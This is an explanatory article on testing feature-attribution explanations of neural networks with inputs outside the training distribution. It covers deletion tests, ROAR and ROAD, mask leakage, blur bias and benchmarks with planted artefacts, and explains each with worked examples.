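# Testing neural network explanations on inputs outside the training distribution

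## How tests of explanations produce inputs a network was never trained on

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, which are set by training on examples. Networks sort medical scans, loan applications and customer reviews, often accurately, but people can't read from the parameters why a particular input led to a particular output. Researchers therefore construct explanations, which are statements in human terms about what a network did with an input. The most common kind is the feature attribution, which scores each part of an input (a word, a pixel, an entry in a record) by its importance to the output.

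Two attribution methods can give quite different scores for the same network and the same sentence, so researchers need to test them. They usually remove the features that an explanation ranks highest, run the network again and measure how much its output changes. The altered input is often unlike anything the network was trained on, such as a sentence with missing words or a photograph covered in grey squares. Since at least 2018, researchers have disagreed about what a network's response to such an input shows.

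### The function and its training data

*Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey of explanation methods, describes a model as a function $f: \mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{Y}$ that needs a value for every feature to produce an output. A classifier outputs a probability for each class, which researchers call the network's confidence in that class. Training fits the function to examples, but the function also accepts inputs unlike those examples. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, and an image classifier returns confidences for any possible combination of pixel values, including television static.

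A network built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero, gives an output for any input. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains that such a network divides the whole input space into regions and applies one linear formula, $f(x) = Vx + a$, within each. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that these classifiers almost always give high confidence at great distances from their training data, so high confidence cannot be treated as a sign that an input is familiar. The theorem does not predict what a network will do with an image containing a grey patch, because pixel values are bounded and the image cannot be infinitely far from the training data.

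The training distribution is the set of possible inputs, with their frequencies, from which the training examples came. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) gives the example of a translation system trained on United Nations documents, for which text messages are out-of-distribution but new United Nations documents are not. The boundary depends on the purpose, and *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) recommends that researchers define the distribution to suit the application. For tests of explanations, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, count an input as out-of-distribution if it does not come from the data distribution used in training. If the network was fine-tuned, meaning trained further for a particular task, they use the distribution of the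 fine-tuning data.

An input can fall outside the training distribution in several ways, such as by containing a symbol that never appeared in training. Hase and colleagues imagine someone fine-tuning BERT, a language model, to label single words from a dictionary as positive or negative. To "remove" a word, the tester replaces it with the mask token, a placeholder for a hidden word. The mask token isn't in the dictionary, so the classifier was never trained to label it, and its output for that token depends largely on its starting weights and training settings.

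Other inputs combine familiar values in an impossible way. An age of nine and twenty years of employment are each common in a population register, but no real record has both. Some inputs are only rare. A person in a hurry might write the review "Soup cold, waiter rude", and a large training set may contain a few like it. Researchers often picture realistic inputs as lying in a thin region of the space of all possible inputs, called the data manifold. That region has no sharp boundary, and an objection that invalidates a test using a mask token may matter little for one using a clipped sentence.

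### Faithfulness, and the missing answer key

The experiments try to measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a prediction. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, say instead that an explanation should accurately reflect the model's behaviour on a particular input. Much of the later argument depends on this difference.

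Jacovi and Goldberg separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that sounds right but does not describe the model. This may be the worst case, since the judge will rely on the explanation. Shanklin and colleagues point out that American consumer lenders who refuse a loan must by law state their principal reasons, which must reflect the actual basis of the decision even if a model made it.

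Engineers test a classifier by comparing its outputs with labels that people have supplied, but attributions usually have no such labels to compare against. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) calls this a paradox, since people want an explanation because they lack the precise knowledge of the model's behaviour needed to check it. Human judges cannot supply the missing labels because, as Jacovi and Goldberg observe, they would not need the explanation if they understood the model. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 300 papers that introduced explanation methods and found that one in three relied only on anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked reasonable.

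Testing an explanation is also different from testing the network's accuracy. Suppose a classifier labels the review "The waiter was never rude" as negative because of the word "rude". The prediction is wrong, but an explanation that puts all its weight on "rude" is right, because that word drove the output. A human reviewer who marked the explanation down for looking silly would be mistakenly grading the classifier.

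### The deletion test

Researchers have no answer key to check an attribution against, so they test what it implies. If certain words mattered most to the output, removing them should change it. In a deletion test, the tester runs the network on the original input and records its confidence in the class it predicts, whether or not that class is correct. The tester then removes the features with the highest attribution scores, runs the unchanged network on what is left, and records its confidence in the same class.

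DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for text classifiers, gave the test its two standard measures. Write $x$ for the input, $R$ for the selected features, $x_R$ for the input with only those features kept, $x_{\setminus R}$ for the input with them removed, and $f(x)_{\hat y}$ for the confidence in the predicted class $\hat y$. Then

$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x)_{\hat y} - f(x_R)_{\hat y}$$

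$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x)_{\hat y} - f(x_{\setminus R})_{\hat y}$$

Sufficiency is the drop in the network's confidence when only the selected features are kept, so a low value is good. Comprehensiveness is the drop when those features are removed, so a high value is good. A negative comprehensiveness means that the network became more confident without the features that supposedly explained its prediction, which counts against the explanation.

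In this example, a classifier labels the review "The soup was cold and the waiter rude" negative with confidence 0.95. All the numbers are invented. One explanation selects "cold" and "rude", a second selects "soup" and "waiter", and the last row contains two words that give no information about the meal.

| Words selected | Confidence with only these words | Sufficiency | Text without them | Confidence | Comprehensiveness |
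|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold, rude | 0.91 | 0.04 | The soup was and the waiter | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| soup, waiter | 0.52 | 0.43 | The was cold and the rude | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| was, and | 0.50 | 0.45 | The soup cold the waiter rude | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Both measures favour "cold" and "rude", as they should. But in the last row, deleting "was" and "and" lowered confidence by 0.10 even though it left the complaint intact, most likely because it broke the grammar. Some of the 0.40 drop in the top row may have the same cause, but the test does not show how much.

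The tester also has to decide how many words to select. DeYoung and colleagues either took as many as human annotators had highlighted on average in that dataset, or removed the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent in turn and averaged the results. They also tested randomly selected words for comparison. On film reviews, the words chosen by LIME (a method that fits a simple model to the network's outputs on many altered copies of the input) had an average sufficiency of 0.093, against 0.330 for random words, where lower is better. On e-SNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the classifier must say whether one sentence follows from the other, attention weights scored 0.583, worse than the 0.487 for random words.

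*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) measures how often an explanation beats 50 random selections of the same size. Across seven language models and four English datasets, explanations lost to random selections more often than they won in 18 of 56 cases under plain deletion. A raw score does not show this, because removing almost anything from a sentence lowers the model's confidence somewhat. Random controls help a great deal in comparing explanations, but they do not fully separate the effect of lost evidence from that of damaged input, because removing an adjective may damage a sentence more or less than removing a conjunction.

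The two measures can also conflict. If "cold" and "rude" are each enough on their own for a negative verdict, an explanation that names only "cold" scores well on sufficiency but badly on comprehensiveness, because removing "cold" leaves "rude" and the verdict stays negative. Shanklin and colleagues show that the measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

### What goes into the gap

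Most networks cannot run on an input with missing features, so a tester needs a replacement rule that specifies what to put in their place. *Explaining by Removing* found 26 explanation methods that depend on removal in some form, and their replacement rules vary widely. In the table, $x_S$ stands for the features kept and $\bar S$ marks those removed.

| Replacement rule | Network output used | What can look unfamiliar |
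|---|---|---|
| Fixed value: zero, a grey pixel, a mask token | $f(x_S, r_{\bar S})$, with $r$ the fixed values | The filler itself |
| Cutting words out of a text | $f$ on the shorter text | Grammar and length |
| Blurring part of an image | $f$ on the blurred image | Sharp and smeared areas side by side |
| Marginal average: values drawn without regard to the features kept | $\mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$ | Impossible combinations |
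| Conditional average: values realistic given the features kept | $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$ | Nothing in principle; errors of estimation in practice |
| One sample from a generative model | $f(x_S, \tilde x_{\bar S})$, with $\tilde x$ the sample | Whatever the generative model gets wrong |

Ideally, the output after removal would depend only on the kept features. Blurring fails this requirement because a large shape, such as a mountain, remains recognisable. The conditional average meets it and keeps inputs realistic, but *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) notes that estimating it is more complex and error-prone than using the alternatives. Simple fillers therefore remain common. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), a recent comparison of methods for images, sets pixels to zero in its deletion test and uses blur in the companion test that adds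 features back, partly because earlier work had found such scores sensitive to the choice of filler.

Deleting words and substituting others can lead to opposite verdicts on the same explanation. In a worked example from Basu and Chakraborty, a classifier gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78, and the explanation selects "gorgeous" and "seductive". The score falls to 0.72 when the other words are deleted and to 0.61 when words from unrelated reviews replace them. The explanation beats 92 per cent of random selections under deletion and 68 per cent under substitution. Some of their measurements show much wider gaps, and neither rule is always stricter. For attention scores from a Llama 3.2 model on e-SNLI, the share of random selections beaten fell from 86.4 per cent under deletion to 42.6 per cent under substitution, while on long film reviews the same model's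 figure rose from 71.3 to 91.8 per cent.

Hase and colleagues tried to measure which rule for removing words disturbs a network least. They trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers from ten random starting points each, removed 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the words at random, and compared accuracy under five rules. The same words were removed each time, so any difference had to come from the rule. Inserting mask tokens and blocking the network's attention to the removed words worked best. Setting the vectors that represent the words to zero lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than mask tokens did. Averaging over substitutes proposed by a language model, which ought to give the most natural text, was regularly more than 10 points less accurate than the best rule. Hase and colleagues treat accuracy as a stand-in for how familiar the inputs are, but this last result makes it risky to accept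 that measure uncritically, because a fluent substitute can carry evidence for the wrong class and so lower accuracy without looking odd.

### Evidence or artefact

Deletion is one of several ways tests leave the training distribution. Masking puts filler where real data would have content. Shuffling gives one record a value from another, which can produce implausible combinations, such as a child with a pension. Interpolation gradually blends an input with a blank one, producing half-faded images. Synthesis adjusts an image until some part of the network responds strongly, and tends to produce patterns that do not appear in photographs. Activation patching copies part of the network's internal state from one run into another. Both inputs may be ordinary, but the later layers receive a mixture that neither would produce on its own.

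All of these raise the question of whether a network's response to an unfamiliar input is evidence about the network or an artefact of the test. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) made the best-known argument that it is an artefact. When performance falls after part of an input is deleted, the tester cannot tell whether the network lost information it needed or failed because the input was unfamiliar. The paper proposed training a new network on the reduced data to find out. The concern is now almost generally accepted, and *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) states it in one sentence as an established finding.

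Hase and colleagues do not fully accept this argument. They reply that for a single trained network the cause of the fall is clear, since the tester replaced some features and the output changed. Asking what would have happened if the altered input had been familiar means asking about a different network with different training. They still object to unfamiliar inputs, because people expect an explanation to reflect what a network learned from data, and the network's responses to such inputs depend heavily on other things.

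Suppose an engineer retrains the soup-review classifier from different random starting values, and the two versions agree on every real review. Both have a confidence of 0.95 on the full soup review, but on the fragment "The soup was and the waiter", the first version's confidence drops to 0.55 and the second's to 0.80 (these figures are also invented). The comprehensiveness of "cold" and "rude" is therefore 0.40 for the first version and 0.15 for the second. Both scores are correct if an explanation is a claim about how one fixed function behaves on any input, because the two networks do differ on the fragment. But if an explanation is a claim about how a network uses what it learned from real reviews, the difference between the scores is noise from training.

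## Removing features and retraining the network

Engineers normally test a classifier on examples from the same distribution as its training data. A deletion test uses inputs from outside that distribution, so a fall in accuracy need not mean that the network has lost information it needed. Sara Hooker and three colleagues at Google Brain raise this objection in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, arguing that a grey filler is uninformative only to a network that has learned in training to ignore it.

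ROAR, short for RemOve And Retrain, is a test that trains a new network on images with features removed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, rates it among the more defensible tests of faithfulness because it explicitly controls for the change in distribution that removing features causes. Work published after ROAR has found that it can give good explanations low scores and poor ones high scores, partly because of the altered images.

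### How ROAR works

A tester who wants to score an attribution method proceeds as follows.

1. Train a network on the original images and compute an attribution for every image in both the training set and the test set.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked pixels, say the top 30 per cent, with a fixed colour (the dataset's average).
3. Train a new network of the same design, from random starting values, on the altered training images.
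4. Measure the new network's accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat with other percentages, and with pixels chosen at random for comparison.

The lower the new network's accuracy, the better the method scores, because it has found pixels whose information the new network could not replace.

Hooker and colleagues did this on a large scale, using ResNet-50, a common image classifier design, and three datasets: ImageNet (1.28 million training photographs of many kinds of object), Food 101 (dishes) and Birdsnap (birds). They tested 18 attribution methods, altering 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the pixels. They also ran a reverse version that keeps the top-ranked pixels and removes the rest. This produced 540 altered datasets. They trained five networks on each, 2,700 in all, to average out the effect of random starting values.

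The main evidence for retraining comes from the random control. The original network classified 76.68 per cent of clean ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5 per cent after the testers replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels. New networks trained on such images reached 63.53 per cent. Retraining therefore recovered 63 of the 76 lost percentage points, so most of the information about what was in the photographs must have survived in a form the original network could not use.

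### An example with a known answer

Hooker and colleagues also built a small artificial dataset in which they knew which features were informative. Each example starts from a random number $z$, and its label $y$ records whether $z$ is positive. The example has 16 features, given by

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}, \qquad y = (z > 0)$$

Here $a$ and $d$ are fixed lists of 16 numbers, $\eta$ is random noise that affects all the features together, and $\epsilon$ is further noise. Only the first four entries of $a$ are nonzero, so only four features contain information about $z$.

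They fitted a linear model and removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, so a ranking that was exactly backwards would have scored well on a deletion test. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 uninformative features, 75 per cent of the total, had been removed, and fell only when the informative ones were removed too.

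The shared noise explains the difference. An even smaller version has three features, $x_1 = z/5 + \eta$, $x_2 = z/10 + \eta$ and $x_3 = \eta$. The third contains no information about $z$, but a model can use it to cancel the noise, because $x_1 - x_3 = z/5$, whose sign always gives the right label. If a tester sets $x_3$ to zero, the same model computes $z/5 + \eta$, which has the right sign only about 56 per cent of the time. A model retrained without $x_3$ can compute $x_1 - x_2 = z/10$ and be right every time.

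This supports using ROAR to find features that hold information about the label that no other feature supplies. ROAR is less convincing as a test of explanations of the first model, which does depend on $x_3$. An explanation that gave $x_3$ a high score would describe that model correctly but would receive a lower rating under ROAR.

### Most methods lose to a random ranking

The large experiments covered three basic attribution methods. The plain gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Integrated gradients adds up these gradients over a series of images that gradually change from black to the real image. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but discards negative signals as they pass back through the network.

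Hooker and colleagues combined each of these with three ways of aggregating attributions. SmoothGrad adds random noise to 15 copies of the image and averages the 15 attributions. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the attributions before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. The controls were a random ranking and a Sobel filter, which detects edges in the image without using the network.

The table gives the accuracy of retrained networks on Birdsnap. Networks trained on clean pictures reached 66.65 per cent. The table's three averaging methods start from the plain gradient.

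| Ranking used to remove pixels | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 60.11 | 51.10 | 38.12 |
| Sobel edge filter | 59.73 | 56.30 | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 62.12 | 58.29 | 56.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 64.79 | 64.12 | 60.30 |
| Guided backpropagation | 58.47 | 55.47 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.44 | 65.33 | 65.02 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 42.88 | 32.98 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad | 41.71 | 33.24 | 9.23 |

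Accuracy fell by about six points when the 90 per cent of pixels ranked highest by integrated gradients were removed, and by more than 28 when a random 90 per cent were removed. The basic methods did no better than random on the other two datasets either, apart from small exceptions such as guided backpropagation at 10 per cent removal. SmoothGrad often gave worse rankings than the basic methods, although it takes 15 times as much computation. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did much better than random, on all three datasets. The basic methods had all appeared to work under the ordinary deletion test, which does not retrain the network.

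Squaring a single attribution, without averaging, made the basic methods slightly better than random. Squaring makes negative scores positive, so the ranking depends only on the size of each score. Squaring alone did not account for the much larger gains of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which Hooker and colleagues left unexplained. They noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, whereas the others removed pixels scattered over the picture.

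### A new network, and information left behind

One objection to ROAR is that it tests a series of retrained networks instead of the one being explained. Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021) point out in *GANMEX*, a paper on choosing replacement images, that ROAR therefore shows how well a method finds the key features of a dataset more than how well it describes a particular network. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation measures, adds that retraining tests do not directly assess the explanation of any single input. For example, an average over a dataset is little help to a bank customer who wants to know why one application failed, and training another network does not explain the one the bank already uses.

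Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they are measuring a different network, but argue that if accuracy falls further than it does under random removal, the removed features were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy does not fall, either the original network did not use those features or the same information was available elsewhere in the image. In the second case, the test gives a good explanation a bad score.

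*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the simplest case in which ROAR rejects a correct explanation. Two features predict the label equally well, and the network uses only the first. A correct explanation identifies the first feature, but when the tester removes it, the retrained network reaches the same accuracy with the second.

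Hooker and colleagues suggest that testers can detect such duplicates by removing more and more features, since accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy is gone. But a faithful explanation gives no importance to a copy that the network doesn't use, so that copy may be among the last features removed, and a random ranking may remove it sooner. Hooker and colleagues accept that this problem affects models that use only a few selected features, and recommend recomputing the attributions for these models after each round of retraining. They consider recomputing unnecessary for deep networks, in which every feature can contribute to the output.

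That reply is not very strong for images. Cai and colleagues observe that standard theory does not guarantee that a trained network uses every relevant feature in proportion to how useful it is. In ROAR's own control, a random tenth of the pixels was enough for 63.53 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, so photographs must contain a lot of duplicated information.

Cai and colleagues also found a more specific fault, which they call the sign issue. Suppose a network distinguishes zebras from tigers. Stripes are visible in most photographs of both animals, but more often in those of zebras, and the network treats them as evidence for "zebra". In zebra photographs the stripes get high positive scores, so ROAR removes them. In tiger photographs they get negative scores, because they count against "tiger", so ROAR leaves them in. After the removal, stripes appear only on tigers. The new network can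 learn that stripes always mean "tiger", and its accuracy stays high even though the attributions were correct. This may partly explain why squaring helped the basic methods, since it makes ROAR remove strongly negative features too.

Cai and colleagues reproduced the finding that basic methods do worse than random under ROAR on three small image datasets. Integrated gradients ranked first among the three methods on one dataset and last on another. Cai and colleagues propose keeping the top-ranked features instead of removing them, and briefly fine-tuning the original network instead of training a new one. The version that needs the least computation adjusts only the last layer. It takes about a hundredth of the computation and leaves most of the explained network unchanged, which partly answers the objection about explaining a different network.

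Their evidence that the new tests are better is weaker. It is mainly that integrated gradients now came first every time, as they expected from theory. A test chosen because it agrees with a theory cannot be independent evidence for that theory. On a larger network, Swin Transformer, integrated gradients did about as badly as random under their tests, and they blame the method rather than the test. Hooker and colleagues had already tried keeping the top-ranked pixels and retraining, and found that all the methods scored about the same.

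### Information in the shape of the mask

In ROAR, the retrained network can also learn to infer the class from the filler. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, imagine a classifier that identifies whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution method highlights the object, so the tester greys out an area on the left in one class and on the right in the other. A retrained network can then get the class from the position of the grey area, even though the object is gone. Accuracy does not fall, so the good explanation gets a bad score.

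They express this with mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that marks which pixels to remove, and $x'$ the altered image. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The left side largely determines how accurate a retrained network can be, and so determines the ROAR score. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the tester wants to measure. The second is the information in the mask. The third is the information the mask would add to the altered image. If the filler is a fixed colour, anyone can find the mask by looking for that colour, so the third term is zero and the left side includes all of the mask's information.

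Rong and colleagues measured this leak on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network on the masks alone, as black-and-white images. With masks from one attribution method, the network reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for a network trained on the full photographs. Much of the accuracy of retrained networks in earlier ROAR experiments may therefore have come from the pattern of removed pixels.

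Their solution is a filler that is hard to spot. They set each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four that share a side with it each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones each have a weight of 1/12. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, they solve the equations for all of them together. They then add a little random noise so that a network cannot detect the averaging. A small network trained to pick out the replaced pixels made almost no mistakes when those pixels had a fixed colour, and far more with the new filler.

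The new filler made the test much more consistent. If an attribution method is good, accuracy should drop quickly when the most important pixels are removed first and slowly when the least important are removed first, so both orders should favour the same methods. Across eight methods, the correlation between the two rankings was -0.01 with the fixed colour and 0.61 with the new filler. When the most important pixels were removed first, switching to the new filler moved SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients from last to first among four related methods.

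With the new filler, retraining also made little difference to the rankings. Rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 in one removal order and 0.94 in the other, compared with 0.15 and 0.09 with the fixed colour. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining and named the resulting method ROAD, for RemOve And Debias. ROAD took 33 seconds to evaluate one attribution method on CIFAR-10, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR.

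ROAD is an improvement for anyone who wants to test image explanations with little compute, and it uses the original network without retraining it. The evidence for ROAD is that different versions of the test agree, but they could agree because they share a bias.

### The bias towards blurry masks

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a bias that ROAR and ROAD share. They start from the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing data cannot add information about its source. Editing an attribution map without access to the network therefore cannot add information about the network. They asked whether such an edit could still improve a ROAR score.

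They prove that it can, using an example with two features. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent coin flips, each 0 or 1, and let the label $Y$ equal $X_1$. Half the time the attribution map gives the first feature the higher score, $(2, 1)$, and half the time it gives the second the higher score, $(1, 2)$. Which feature scores higher depends on the network and the attribution method. The tester replaces the higher-scoring feature with 0, which leaves three possible inputs, and trains a new classifier on them.

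| Altered input | How often it occurs | Best guess for $Y$ | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1/4 | 1 | 100% |
| (0, 1) | 1/4 | either | 50% |
| (0, 0) | 1/2 | 0 | 75% |

The best possible accuracy is therefore 75 per cent. We can edit the map by replacing both scores with their sum, which is always 3, and subtracting a tiny amount from the second. The edited map is the same in every case, so it contains no information about the network. But it always ranks the first feature higher, so the tester always removes $X_1$. The remaining input contains no information about $Y$, so accuracy drops to 50 per cent and ROAR rates the edited map above the original.

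The example is contrived because the edit happens to favour the one feature that determines the label. But it shows that a map can score well by highlighting the informative parts of the data, regardless of whether or how the network uses them.

Song and colleagues then tried two simple edits on real attribution maps, max-pooling and a Gaussian blur. Max-pooling replaces each score with the highest score in its immediate neighbourhood, and both edits turn scattered dots into patches. The researchers tested each edit on three datasets (CIFAR-10, SVHN's house numbers and CUB-200's birds), with nine kinds of map (including the random and edge-filter controls) and three removal percentages, which makes 81 comparisons. Max-pooling improved the ROAR score in 74 of them and blurring in 76. Under ROAD, they improved it in 76 and 78 respectively, so ROAD's less visible filler did not remove the bias.

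These counts show that a better ROAR score does not prove a closer link between a map and the network. They record only the direction of each change, and some of the changes were small. The theorem does not prove that an edited map is a worse explanation. Squaring the scores is also an edit made without access to the network, but it can bring out information that was already in the map and was misused in the ranking.

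A comparison of two random masks on CUB-200 suggests why patches do so well. One mask removed scattered pixels, and the other removed a single rectangle of the same area. The table gives the accuracy of the retrained networks.

| Share of picture removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56% | 65.86% |
| 30% | 72.69% | 43.84% |
| 50% | 70.99% | 28.15% |
| 70% | 67.72% | 17.05% |
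| 90% | 61.95% | 5.33% |

Hiding half of a picture behind a random rectangle reduces accuracy far more than removing scattered pixels from nine tenths of it, even though neither mask depends on the network. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar (Rong and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.89 on CIFAR-10), so a network can use the surrounding pixels to make up for a missing one, but it can't make up for a missing head or wing this way.

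This casts doubt on the best results in the original ROAR experiments. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad beat a random ranking by wide margins, but the random ranking removed scattered pixels, while Hooker and colleagues had noticed that these two methods removed whole objects. VarGrad lowered accuracy to 33 per cent on Birdsnap with half the pixels removed, and the random rectangle lowered it to 28 per cent on CUB-200. Because the datasets and training differ, these figures don't establish whether a rectangle would lower accuracy more than VarGrad on the same pictures. A tester could find out by adding random rectangles to the controls.

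Song and colleagues also compared unedited maps. They measured each map's blurriness by its total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring scores, which is low for smooth maps. A linear fit using total variation alone accounted for 82 to 95 per cent of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods. That could partly reflect real quality, since a method that correctly finds a bird will produce a smooth patch. The blurring experiment is better evidence of bias because it kept the network and the original attribution the same. Song and colleagues recommend reporting total variation next to ROAR and ROAD scores rather than abandoning either test.

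### Datasets with planted answers

Another approach is to control what the network learns, so that the tester knows the right attribution in advance. Zhou and colleagues give the example of X-ray images from a general hospital and a cancer centre. The cancer centre stamps the time in a corner of its images, and more of its patients have cancer. A network may learn to detect the stamp instead of the disease, and people hope that attributions will reveal this. To test whether they do, Zhou and colleagues added such artefacts to ordinary data.

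If every cancer image carries an artefact such as a stamp, a network might still rely on the medical signs instead. Researchers therefore first weaken the link between the original images and the labels. In a task with two classes, they keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. A classifier that uses only the original content then has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. If $r$ is 0.5, the labels are random and the original content doesn't help predict them. The researchers then add the artefact to images with the new positive label. A network that scores 95 per cent on a reasonably large test set must be using the artefact, since it would have a negligible chance of doing so by luck.

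A good explanation of such a network should assign nearly all importance to the area that the artefact can affect. That area matters even in images without the artefact, because the network can use the artefact's absence as evidence for the other class. Zhou and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for overlooking this and for assuming without proof that a network used the planted feature. In one benchmark, which showed dogs and birds on backgrounds that indicated the class, they found that a network could reach high accuracy from the animals alone.

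Researchers trained 100 networks to distinguish pairs of similar bird species, using random labels and one of five artefacts: a watermark, blurring, added noise, or a change in brightness or hue. About 70 of the networks passed 95 per cent accuracy. The researchers tried five attribution methods on these networks, and none consistently assigned nearly all the importance to the affected area. SHAP, which estimates each feature's contribution by averaging over many combinations of features, did best. When the affected area covered 40 per cent of the image, SHAP placed an average of 69 per cent of the importance there, compared with about 40 per cent for a random map. The methods often detected a watermark's presence more easily than its absence. SHAP also did better on more visible watermarks, although people most need help with artefacts they cannot see.

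For text, the results were worse for attention and better for rationale models. Zhou and colleagues gave random labels to beer reviews, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The network reached 97 per cent accuracy, which it could do only by using these articles. The articles made up 7.9 per cent of the words but received only 8.6 per cent of the attention weight. Rationale models, which select a few words and classify the text from those words alone, picked out the articles almost perfectly. They did less well when only the articles in one half of each review matched the label, and sometimes selected articles from the wrong half.

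Planted answers avoid several of ROAR's problems. The tester examines the same network that the attribution describes and can score the attribution without deleting anything, although methods such as LIME and SHAP still alter inputs to compute their attributions. The planted feature has no duplicate elsewhere in the input, and blurring a map does not improve its score if the blur spreads importance outside the affected area.

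The result applies only to a network trained for the test, on an artefact that the tester chose. A method that finds a watermark may still miss a subtler pattern in real X-rays. The score also does not measure whether a map correctly identifies which part of the watermark the network uses. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend that, before developers analyse their real network, they train others that are certain to use known features and check that the attribution method finds those features.

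## Explaining one fixed network, and training it on masked inputs

Hase and colleagues argue against retraining on the grounds that a retrained network is a different network. They add that the cause of a fall in the original network's confidence is clear. The tester runs that network on two inputs that differ only in the replaced features, so replacing them must have caused the fall.

The reply is correct, but it establishes less than a tester usually wants. Suppose the soup-review classifier's confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.70 when the tester replaces "cold" with a mask token. The swap both removed "cold" and added a strange symbol. Saying "cold contributed 0.25" attributes the whole drop to the missing word, although the symbol may have caused part of it.

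Hase and colleagues accept that an ordinary network's response to a masked sentence is real, but they don't defend deletion tests on such networks, because they think this response is the wrong thing to report. They call the fault social misalignment, a term from Jacovi and Goldberg. An explanation is socially misaligned if people expect it to convey one kind of information and it conveys another. Jacovi and Goldberg had in mind classifiers that select a few words and then classify the text from those words alone. Readers assume that the selected words led to the decision, but such a classifier may reach a decision first and then select words to match.

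Hase and colleagues suggest that people expect feature attributions to show how a network has come to treat features as evidence for or against an answer. People do not expect the scores to depend on the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the order of its training examples, or on the model prior, the tendencies the network's design gives it before it sees any data. Training corrects much of the influence of the seed and prior on familiar inputs, but the network has no data from which to learn about unfamiliar ones.

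### A classifier that never saw the mask token

Hase and colleagues' example of a BERT classifier for single dictionary words shows how this distorts a score. Each input is one word, so removing it leaves a lone mask token, and every comprehensiveness score is

$$f(\text{word})_{\hat y} - f(\text{mask})_{\hat y}$$

The dictionary data determine only the first term. BERT's original training, in which it predicted hidden words, included the token but provided no information about whether it is positive or negative.

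Suppose an engineer trains this classifier twice with different seeds. The two networks agree on every word in the dictionary, but the first gives the mask token a 0.50 chance of being positive and the second gives it 0.90. (These numbers are also invented.)

| Word | Predicted class | Confidence, both networks | Drop in first network | Drop in second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | positive | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
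| dreadful | negative | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.87 |

The two words matter about equally by the first network's scores, but "dreadful" matters more than ten times as much as "superb" by the second's. Yet both networks have learned the same thing about both words. The difference comes entirely from a number that no training example determined.

The example is extreme. If a tester masks only "cold" in the soup review, the network's response still depends heavily on what it learned about "rude". Misalignment therefore varies in degree, and it probably grows with the share of the input that the tester removes. Sufficiency tests, which may keep only 5 per cent of the words, come closest to the dictionary case.

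### Arbitrary behaviour is still behaviour

A critic could accept all of this and still want the scores. The second network does lean towards "positive" when it receives a mask token, and that is as much a fact about its parameters as its response to "superb". An auditor who has to describe one network may not care how another would have turned out. Networks trained with different seeds can also differ on real reviews, and faithful explanations of them should then differ too, so the seed's influence is not in itself a defect.

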